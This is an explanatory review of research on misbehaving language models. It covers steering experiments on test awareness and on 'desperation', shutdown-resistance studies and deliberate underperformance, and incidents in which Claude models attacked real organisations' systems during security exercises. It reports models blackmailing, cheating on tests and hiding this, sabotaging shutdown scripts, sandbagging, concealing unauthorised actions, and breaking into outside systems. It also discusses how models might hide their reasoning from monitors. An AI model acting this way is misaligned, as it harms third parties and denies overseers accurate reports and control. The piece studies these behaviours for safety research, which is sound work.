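Anthropic tried to reduce the problem in Claude Opus 4.5 by removing honeypot-like scenarios from its training. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early snapshot mentioned tests in 17.1% of the institute's scenarios when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But mentions increased again later in training, and Anthropic reports that the finished model ended at about the same level as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

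Steering affected Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In long conversations, suppressing awareness of tests modestly increased misconduct, but steering with random features also increased it, though less, so part of the effect came from steering itself. Some of the vectors slightly raised the rate of blackmail, while two other tests of harmful actions showed no change. Some vectors even improved the model's behaviour on measures of flattery and of going along with deception. Anthropic concludes that awareness of tests influenced Opus 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5, but it used different vectors and tests, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

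For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, the researchers made better-matched controls from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Subtracting the vector for awareness of tests still increased misconduct moderately, mostly by making the model more likely to help users who wanted to misuse it. Anthropic found much smaller changes in deception. A less suspicious model may take more requests at face value, which would explain this pattern without any change in its values.

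One of the three vectors used for Claude Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. It came from contrasting an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't, so it reflects the behaviour under study as well as awareness of being watched. If subtracting it changes how the model behaves, the change may not be due to reduced awareness.

A tool that describes activations in text also found unspoken suspicion in this model. In one training task, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. It broke another test, deleted the file and didn't mention this in its report. It never wrote about grading, but the tool's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens. The researchers are inclined to trust these descriptions because there were so many of them, even though their autoencoder had no feature for a grader. However, the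 prompt specified that most of the reward came from passing the tests, so the tool may partly have been describing the prompt. The researchers didn't test whether any such suspicion affected what the model did.

According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models, and its internal states largely distinguish tests from real use. Recognising tests has so far had modest effects on its behaviour. Models can also mistake real use for a test, as when Claude models attacked real systems that they said they took for a simulation.

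All these experiments are limited because nobody knows how the steered model would have behaved in a real situation of the same kind. One way around this is to train a model whose behaviour in and out of tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently when someone evaluates them. With such a model, researchers can check whether subtracting a vector makes it behave as it does outside tests or in some other way.

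### "Desperation" and blackmail

In the second study, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for internal states that resemble emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises the work. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then ran the stories back through the model, found the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion, and used it as that emotion's vector.

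To test whether vectors made this way just detect emotional words, the researchers used prompts that differed only in a number. In each prompt, a user said they had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. As the dose rose towards a lethal one, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Since only the number changed, the vectors' activity must have depended on what the dose meant for the user.

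The researchers then measured the vectors' activity during a blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector first became active while the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It became active again as the model wrote its response, and peaked when the model noted that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. The activity returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

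The same vector thus tracks the desperation of whichever character matters at that point in the text. Anthropic describes these representations as mostly local, meaning they reflect what the model is reading or about to write rather than a lasting mood.

Without steering, an early snapshot of the model chose blackmail in 22% of runs. The released version rarely blackmails anyone. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives a rate of 72% with more "desperate" and less "calm", and 0% with steering in the opposite direction. Anthropic describes steering with each vector separately, so these two figures don't show how much each vector contributed.

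Other emotions had different effects. Steering the model away from "nervous" made blackmail more common. Moderate steering toward "anger" also made it more common, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. These differences make it unlikely that blackmail was simply a general reaction to steering.

The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. One task required a function that would add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt, grew stronger after each failure, and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only because of a pattern in the test data. It weakened once the shortcut passed the tests. This pattern alone is poor evidence that desperation caused the cheating, because a count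 of failures would also have risen until the model cheated. The steering results are stronger evidence, because adding the "desperate" vector made cheating more common and adding the "calm" vector made it less common.

Reducing "calm" increased cheating as much as adding "desperate" did, and it made the model's reasoning agitated, with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" sometimes left the reasoning composed and methodical, so someone who read only the chain of thought would have seen no sign of the state that made cheating more likely.

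Anthropic calls these states "functional emotions" because they affect behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. It says the results don't show whether the model feels anything.

### Why calm is not always safer

Results from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that trying to prevent desperation-driven cheating by keeping a model calm could backfire. The researchers took real programming sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and generated new continuations from that point while steering the model.

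This time, steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering toward "frustration" and "paranoia" made them rarer. Positive emotion vectors also led the model to act without stopping to think, and negative ones made it deliberate more. In sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought. Anthropic suggests that negative states might make the model ruminate, as they do in people.

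These findings concern a different model and a different kind of misconduct from the blackmail result, so they don't contradict it. Blackmail takes some planning, whereas the destructive actions mostly happened because the model didn't stop to consider the risks. But the findings mean that a developer couldn't use "calm" as a general safety control, or treat a low level of "desperate" as a sign that nothing is wrong.

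### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, a short critique by a Cambridge cosmologist, argues that the vectors may not track emotions at all. It sets out two hypotheses:

- Functional emotions: the model has states that work like emotions, and these drive its behaviour.
- Situational contexts: the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options it has left or whether anyone is watching, and continues the text in a way that fits. The emotion vectors pick up part of this because people describe such situations in emotional language.

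Suppose the model represents a situation by two numbers, one for how few options remain and one for how closely someone is monitoring it. Stories about desperate characters differ from other stories mainly in the first number, so the "desperate" vector is (1, 0). A model with few options left, at (3, 0), has a reading of 3 along this vector. Adding (2, 0) to its activations makes it behave as if it had even fewer options, which may well mean cheating. Steering works here even though neither number is an emotion. A model that is hiding a violation from a monitor, at (0, 3), has a reading of 0, so an alarm based on emotion vectors would miss it.

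Peiris finds support for the second hypothesis in the results for Claude Mythos Preview, where steering with either "paranoia", an emotion, or "perfectionist", a personality trait, reduced destructive actions. Both may have put the model into a careful, risk-aware context, but the results fit equally well if both simply led the model to deliberate more, which Anthropic measured.

In another task, the model tried to prove an inequality that had no proof. "Desperate" rose as its attempts failed, and fell when it settled for a trivial special case. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose at the end, as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. But people are also satisfied with wrong proofs when they believe them, so this result doesn't favour either hypothesis.

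Peiris also argues that real desperation should have made the model's writing look desperate rather than composed. This isn't a strong argument, because a state can affect a model's choice without affecting the tone in which the model explains it. Elsewhere, Peiris says that steering with desperation changed the model's tone but not the outcome, which is the reverse of what Anthropic reported.

The proposed test concerns two sessions in which early versions of Claude Mythos Preview hid what they had done. In one, the model gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have and wrote its code to erase itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and reported a wider margin of error than it needed to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic's researchers reported autoencoder features for these sessions, including ones for concealment and strategic manipulation,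 but did not report emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, Peiris would conclude that the states most important for safety lie outside the emotions. If the vectors and features rose and fell together, the emotional account would hold.

This test takes few resources and is worth running, because it would show whether an alarm based on emotion vectors could detect concealment. It is less useful for choosing between the hypotheses. A flat reading would show that concealment isn't emotional, but desperation could still drive blackmail. A strong reading would be consistent with both hypotheses, since Peiris expects situations and emotions to be correlated.

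The critique also suggests measuring the angles between features and emotion vectors. Anthropic had done this for a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", and the closest emotions were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the overlap is probably real. But each emotion vector accounts for less than 2% of the feature (0.13² ≈ 0.017), so most of what the feature represents is something other than hatred, disgust or rage.

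Researchers could separate the hypotheses by varying emotion and situation independently. They could collect stories in which a calm person has one option and seven minutes left, and others in which a desperate person has many options and plenty of time. One vector would then represent the described feeling, and a second would represent the narrowing of options. If only the second vector increased blackmail, Peiris would be right about that behaviour.

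Anthropic has partly conceded the problem. Peiris quotes its researchers as accepting that details of the settings used to elicit an emotion may have influenced the vectors. The Tylenol experiment doesn't resolve the problem, because changing the dose changes the situation as well as any fear.

The two hypotheses may also be less distinct than they look. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross explain that human emotions depend on appraisal, which is how a person evaluates a situation as new, relevant or controllable. A representation of having no options and little time could be part of what makes a state count as desperation.

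Goldenberg and Gross raise a different objection, that Claude's emotion vectors only shift its output, as any other part of the context would, and probably represent the meaning of emotional words. Emotions in people, by contrast, temporarily reorganise how the mind works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. The results for Claude Mythos Preview count somewhat against their objection, because steering changed whether the model stopped to think before it acted. But the vectors are mostly local, so there is little evidence of the sustained change Goldenberg and Gross have in mind. Comparing attention weights with and without steering could directly test their claim about attention.

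### Between the state and the action

Suspicion of a test and desperation both causally affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. The evidence about how they work without steering is better for desperation in one respect, because researchers could watch it rise and fall with events during a run. By contrast, the features for awareness of being tested hardly differed between harmful and harmless responses.

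Neither study traces how the model arrives at the state. A honeypot contains many possible clues, including the convenient maintenance window, the incriminating emails and the tidy deadline, and the steering results don't show which of them made the model suspicious. Editing the clues one at a time would be a first step towards finding out. Anthropic suggests using circuit-finding methods to trace the remaining steps, though these have mostly worked on prompts much shorter than a folder of company emails.

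Researchers also know little about how a model's internal state leads to an action. The best clue is the link between emotions, deliberation and destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview. To test whether deliberation is the connecting step, researchers could make the model think before every action and then add the "peaceful" vector. If destructive actions still became more common, the vector would have to work in some other way.

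The rate of a behaviour alone may not show why it changed. In one session, Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to finish a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Both adding and subtracting the "unsafe and risky code" feature made such attempts rarer. When the researchers subtracted it, the model never considered searching the memory and kept working by ordinary means. When they added it, the model often declared the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the idea of the risky action and a negative judgement of it.

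Suspicion and desperation might also affect each other in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For example, a model focused on a seven-minute deadline may be less likely to detect signs that the scenario is staged. If so, steering with "desperate" could increase blackmail partly by reducing suspicion. Researchers could test this by measuring the awareness features during steering, then repeating the steering with those features held at their original level to see how much of the increase in blackmail remains.

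## Why models resisted shutdown in a test

Anthropic's researchers changed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 did by editing its activations. Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated another worrying behaviour, resistance to shutdown, by reading a model's written reasoning, forming a hypothesis and rewriting the model's instructions, all without examining its internals.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) described the original test in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. They ran it at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. An agent worked through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a notice that the computer would shut down, and it could edit the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

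When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with it. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

### Changing the instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They rebuilt the test from Palisade's transcripts and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent fetched each problem with a command called next_task and had to submit all its answers together at the end. On its third use of the command, the agent was warned that the next use would shut the computer down, so an agent that obeyed could never submit its answers.

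The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the agent called next_task immediately after the warning. In the last version, which had no such conflict, they checked whether the agent obeyed a request to shut down.

| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Instructions say a shutdown message may come and the agent must comply | 84% |
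| Instructions say that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| First version's instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Gemini complied in only 7% of runs, but in the other 93% it often tried to submit early or save its results rather than sabotage the shutdown. Counting these attempts as noncompliance also helps explain why Gemini complied with Palisade's instruction only 84% of the time here but always did in Palisade's own test, which counted only successful sabotage. Still, some of the remaining 16% were attempts to disable or rename the script.

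The hypothesis came from Gemini's reasoning. Whenever it didn't comply in the second version, it wrote that it needed to finish the maths task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game may assume that the puzzle is to take it anyway. They report the 89% figure only for runs in which Gemini didn't comply, so it isn't clear whether this idea led to the resistance or was common in all runs.

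The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Neither model resisted shutdown in 500 runs of each version. Zero cases in 500 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and zero in 1,000 runs is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

However, the third version changed two things. It gave shutdown priority, and it told the agent to keep calling next_task, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. The researchers counted calls to next_task, so some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from the agent learning how to comply rather than which instruction to put first.

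### Palisade's clearer instructions

Schlatter and colleagues had also tried to remove the conflict, with less success. They wrote four clearer prompts, the strongest of which gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's models often still disabled the script. Codex-mini, a coding model, did so in 47% of runs despite being told to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

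Palisade's prompts also worked less well than Google DeepMind's own prompts when DeepMind's researchers tried them in their version of the test. The researchers take this as more evidence that small changes in wording have large effects. That inference is reasonable, but the result also weakens the claim that unclear priorities were the whole cause, because Palisade's strongest prompt states the priority about as clearly as possible.

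Unclear priorities do not easily explain two of Palisade's other results. OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions above a user's, yet moving the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the developer's made sabotage more common. When the researchers warned models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down, resistance rose substantially in every model tested. Schlatter and colleagues suggest that models may sometimes act to survive, but note that the warning is unrealistic and that the models probably recognised it as fiction.

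OpenAI doesn't release o3's reasoning, so the researchers could not check it the way Google DeepMind had checked Gemini's. When they asked models afterwards to explain themselves, many admitted the sabotage and said they had wanted to finish the task. Others claimed their instructions were to override the shutdown.

### What the results show about motive

The best evidence against a strong survival drive is the version of the test in which shutdown came after the maths. All three models complied every time, although an agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have had the same reason to resist. Resistance therefore seems to have depended on the task being unfinished.

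The success of the clarified instructions is weaker evidence about motive, because an agent with a mild preference for survival would also comply if it gave more weight to a clear order. Google DeepMind accepts that the results do not rule out such a preference.

Google DeepMind's test of a threat to wipe the model doesn't rule out a mild preference either, because it used the threat only with instructions that already produced full compliance. Such a preference is more likely to show when the instructions leave the agent some choice, and Palisade's warning did increase resistance under weaker instructions. The obvious next experiment is to add the threat to the version with 84% compliance. With 1,000 runs with the threat and 1,000 without it, a fall to 79% would be easy to detect.

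Another explanation, from a commenter on Palisade's post, is that reasoning models are trained on tasks graded by a program and may go on acting as if a hidden program were grading them. The commenter rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule, under which the agent earned points for the maths until a shutdown notice came, and after that only for shutting down. Shutdown avoidance fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and 1 in 100 for codex-mini. When the commenter added a warning much like Palisade's, the rate rose to only 2 in 100 for o4-mini and did not rise for the other two. The commenter had tuned the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the o3 result is the least likely to reflect that tuning.

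This is further evidence that the models were mainly trying to complete a task. People disagree about how reassuring that is. A critic in the comments on Google DeepMind's post argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the very reasoning that makes capable agents dangerous, since being switched off would interfere with almost any goal. On this view, a clear instruction stops the reasoning in one case but not in others.

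One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If an agent is only protecting the task it has just received, a developer can add a rule that shutdown always comes first. If the agent has its own goal that persists across conversations, that rule may fail. The critic answered that an agent could work out the value of avoiding shutdown from scratch in every conversation.

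The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether plain-language rules meant to override other instructions keep working as agents become more capable. The evidence is mixed even for 2025 models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that Palisade later found some Codex models occasionally resisting under the clarified instructions too. It suggests that models trained for programming tend to pursue anything that looks like a coding puzzle, but outsiders can't examine those models to check. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication, proposes trying to reproduce the resistance without unclear instructions, for example by making the shutdown look like a system fault.

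### The same method on deliberate underperformance

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya, 2026) applied the same approach to a test that models seemed to fail on purpose. The model read a document saying that its developers would not deploy it and would remove some of its knowledge if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, though it could answer nearly every question correctly.

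R1's reasoning often quoted a sentence from its instructions saying the developers wanted to determine whether they could deploy it, and R1 inferred that they wanted a low score. After Gerson and Aditya removed this sentence and reworked the document, R1's rate of low scores fell to 4.2% and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero. They conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the behaviour.

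But the edits don't isolate the effect of that confusion, because they also made the document longer and moved the consequences of a high score into a change log, with a note that the section had been removed so that models wouldn't see it. According to the log, the policy still applied, but an agent might have paid less attention to it there. Removing only the misleading sentence would have been a better test.

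This difficulty applies generally to explaining behaviour by editing prompts. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), a related set of investigations, found such edits by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but warns that it can be hard to know what an edit has changed.

### Starting with the simplest method

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team was disappointed with progress towards that goal and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models, agents and long chains of thought. It now chooses problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe and measures progress with what it calls proxy tasks.

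A proxy task has a measurable outcome and stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, researchers might eventually want to tell whether a future model that misbehaves is scheming or confused. As a proxy, they can look today for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a particular misbehaviour. If they correctly predict the effect of the change, they have some evidence that they understood the cause.

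The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as reading the reasoning, changing the prompt, probing and steering, and developing more complex ones only if these fail. In the shutdown case, the researchers stopped after the first two. Looking inside Gemini would have taken a lot of resources, and they no longer think that studying activations is inherently more rigorous than studying behaviour. Their main example of a simple method that uses activations is steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less suspicious that it is being tested. A vector made from one pair of prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoder features.

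Stopping early was reasonable for learning how to make Gemini comply. But the internal steps that led from the instructions to the action are still unknown, so we can't tell from this work whether a Codex model resists for the same reason as Gemini.

In their 2026 survey of over 200 papers, Zhang and colleagues define practical success more narrowly. Researchers first locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, then intervene on them, and they succeed if this improves the model's alignment, capability or efficiency. Examples include reducing confusion between languages and skipping redundant layers to save computation. The shutdown fix also improved behaviour, but without first locating the parts responsible. Even when intervening on a model's internals helps, it may be unnecessary if a better prompt or better training data would help as much.

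### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The team's work on sparse autoencoders was a major reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how much accuracy would make them useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising when a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted help with something harmful.

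The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some test prompts were disguised with tricks for getting past a model's safeguards that were not in the training data. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

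The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

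The comparison slightly favoured the ordinary probe. The features had revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts ending in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before the test. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have relied on them.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. They imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, then asked whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to the options would improve results on new examples. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose one of these probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly.

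Sparse autoencoder probes also brought no average gain when the researchers reduced the training data to as few as two examples or made one label rare, although they were selected on up to 40 tasks. When the researchers mislabeled some training examples, these probes again did no better than ordinary logistic regression, and they often did worse on eight tasks with altered test data. One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" after a change of language. The eight features chosen for it included one for living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by just 0.024, so irrelevant features explain little of the problem.

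Some of the same researchers had been more optimistic in an earlier post, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as substantially more negative. The later probes for tool calls were also more accurate on raw activations than on features. Google DeepMind mentions one partial exception, a study in which sparse autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information but performed worse when the data was only in English.

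These results concern cases where researchers already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal or a feature for whether a model recognises a person's name. Researchers used related methods to find the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could have found it with a probe only if they had already guessed it was there.

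### When a task stops tracking the aim

A proxy task can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes that it ought to lie. The detector would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from their aim, and to replace it when it does.

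That advice is hard to follow when the aim can't be measured. In the shutdown case, the aim was to find out whether the model was misaligned, and the task was to restore compliance. Full compliance completed the task but didn't rule out a mild survival preference. The researchers noticed the difference because they ran the version without a conflict and compared their results with Palisade's. Otherwise, they might have thought 100% compliance settled whether the model was misaligned.

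Other critics worry more about the research such tasks discourage. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, so researchers who must justify each project by its likely effect may miss the most important discoveries. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It recommends checking most exploratory work after about two weeks. Its account of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly supports the critics, since Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for confirming a result but not for reaching it.

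### Models that hide their reasoning

The more serious objection is that simple methods may fail on the models that matter most. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal statement by an OpenAI researcher, defends the goal of full understanding. It compares simple methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to a debugger that shows everything the program is doing. The difference would matter most for a scheming model, whose behaviour might look the same as an honest one's. Gao also expects many simple methods to stop working at some point, and people who never knew why they worked would get no warning.

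Commenters on the essay add that relying on written reasoning as a signal gives models a reason to hide it. If developers train or select models based on that reasoning, they may get models whose reasoning nobody can read. Gemini wrote about trying to save its progress, so researchers could quickly diagnose why it resisted shutdown. A scheming model could leave out its motive, and could also obey every clarified instruction because it recognised the test. Written reasoning can mislead even when a model isn't scheming, as it misled investigators of the Claude models that attacked real systems.

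Google DeepMind accepts much of this in a companion post to its December essay. It calls the shutdown case an attempt at an easier problem, describes the readability of reasoning as fragile, and expects that future models may reason in vectors instead of words. It proposes that investigators gather only enough evidence about one incident to decide whether the model was scheming or confused, which is a more modest goal than proving a model safe. They can combine several methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way. *Model Incrimination* (2026) builds six test environments for practising this, on the grounds that bad behaviour alone doesn't establish a bad motive.

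Researchers can't yet rely on fully understanding a model as an alternative defence. Leo Gao reports progress on small models. A circuit found in 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels, while newer work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the newer circuits come from models trained specially to be easier to understand. On the strictest tests of whether an explanation is complete, every existing method scores zero. One critic doubts that full understanding is possible, because a person can't keep in mind all the detail that a large model has learned, and models often compensate when researchers disable a part.

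Neither approach can yet detect when a capable model hides its reasoning. Giving up work on full understanding would still be a mistake, because that work may take many years and simple methods may stop working before it is finished. In the meantime, probes and steering offer some protection because they don't depend on what the model writes, though training against them could teach a model to evade them too.

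*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a third approach, training an AI assistant to interpret models. One part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. The assistant should improve with more data and computing power, and people can inspect the list. But as with natural language autoencoders, a description can be useful for predicting behaviour without accurately describing the model's reasons. Researchers would need to test the assistant on models in which they had planted hidden motives.

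## What Claude believed when it attacked real systems

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that four Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to get into a machine belonging to an invented company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, and the prompts did not specify which systems were out of bounds. Anthropic counts seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. It found them only when it searched old transcripts, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

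Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It searched for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the invented company in its task and attacked it in four runs. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. Anthropic has studied that case less closely than the other three.

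A model that attacks a real company because it sincerely believes the company is part of an exercise has made a factual mistake, and better information should stop it. Better information may not help if the model suspects that the company is real and attacks anyway. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) favoured the first explanation. Relying on the models' written reasoning, it described them as acting on a false belief that the systems were part of the exercise, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also treated the behaviour of the internal model, the newest of the three, as somewhat reassuring, because that model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

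On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its strong claim about what Claude believed, conceding that it should not have relied solely on Claude's own account of its beliefs. It now described two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing, and recklessness is a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

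### What the models wrote

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 wrote early in the run that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that certified its secure connections, although they were genuine, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It never tested this conclusion. When automated security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. Anthropic also found five places where the model responded to a sign of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of those steps was harmful.

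The internal model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. It found mixed evidence, including genuine security certificates but also some replies that seemed too fast, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable.

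To test whether Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence fairly, the researchers showed other copies of it each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the earlier record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as real. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

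Some of this gap is reasonable, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, while the original model was working on its task. The copies also hadn't read that there was no internet access. Suppose that statement made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each result was four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one result, the odds would still favour a simulation by 99 to 4. After four independent results, they would favour the real internet by 256 to 99, so a model that weighed hundreds of such results fairly should have concluded that it was on the real internet.

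However, the results weren't independent, because a good enough replica of the internet would have produced all of them. It would then matter whether anyone would build such a replica for one exercise. A useful control would give the copies the original prompt and a single result, but none of the model's own actions. If they still judged most results to be real, the prompt could not explain the gap, and the model's commitment to its plan would be a more likely cause.

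The same comparison is fairer for the internal model, because the researchers limited it to the period when the model reasoned about whether the internet was real. Copies judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. The model again concluded that the internet was simulated in 75% of replays of this period, so the wrong conclusion was typical of the model in that situation.

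### Asking the models partway through

The researchers also cut the transcripts at many points, inserted a question from a person and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and was close to zero by the time the model published the package.

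The model seems to have gradually talked itself out of a doubt, but changes to its transcript also had an effect. Twice during the run, a summary replaced older parts of the transcript. Acknowledgement fell to almost nothing after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second. The model's answers may therefore have depended on what each summary preserved rather than on a view it held throughout.

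Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back its concerns when communicating with people. But asking for a private answer may also encourage a model to invent a confession. The researchers could check this by asking both versions of the question in an exercise with no outside connection. If acknowledgement doubled there too, the wording would explain the increase.

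The contradictions between answers are harder to explain away. Whenever Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it said there was a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. It had seen no new evidence in between, so the two answers can't both reflect a stable estimate.

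The other models conceded more. When the researchers suggested to the internal model that it had been biased, it agreed at least partly every time, and in 28% of answers it also switched to saying the environment was real. In 89% of answers, Opus 4.7 said it was dealing with a real company, and in 75% it said it had authorisation. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had no authorisation. These were leading questions, and a model that tends to accept criticism might have given the same answers after a properly authorised test.

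Anthropic acknowledges that the phrasing of its questions affected the answers. It still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is surprising because relying on written reasoning had led to the July mistake.

### Changing the evidence

Resampling is a better test of whether a belief drove the attack because it doesn't rely on what the model says about itself. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less.

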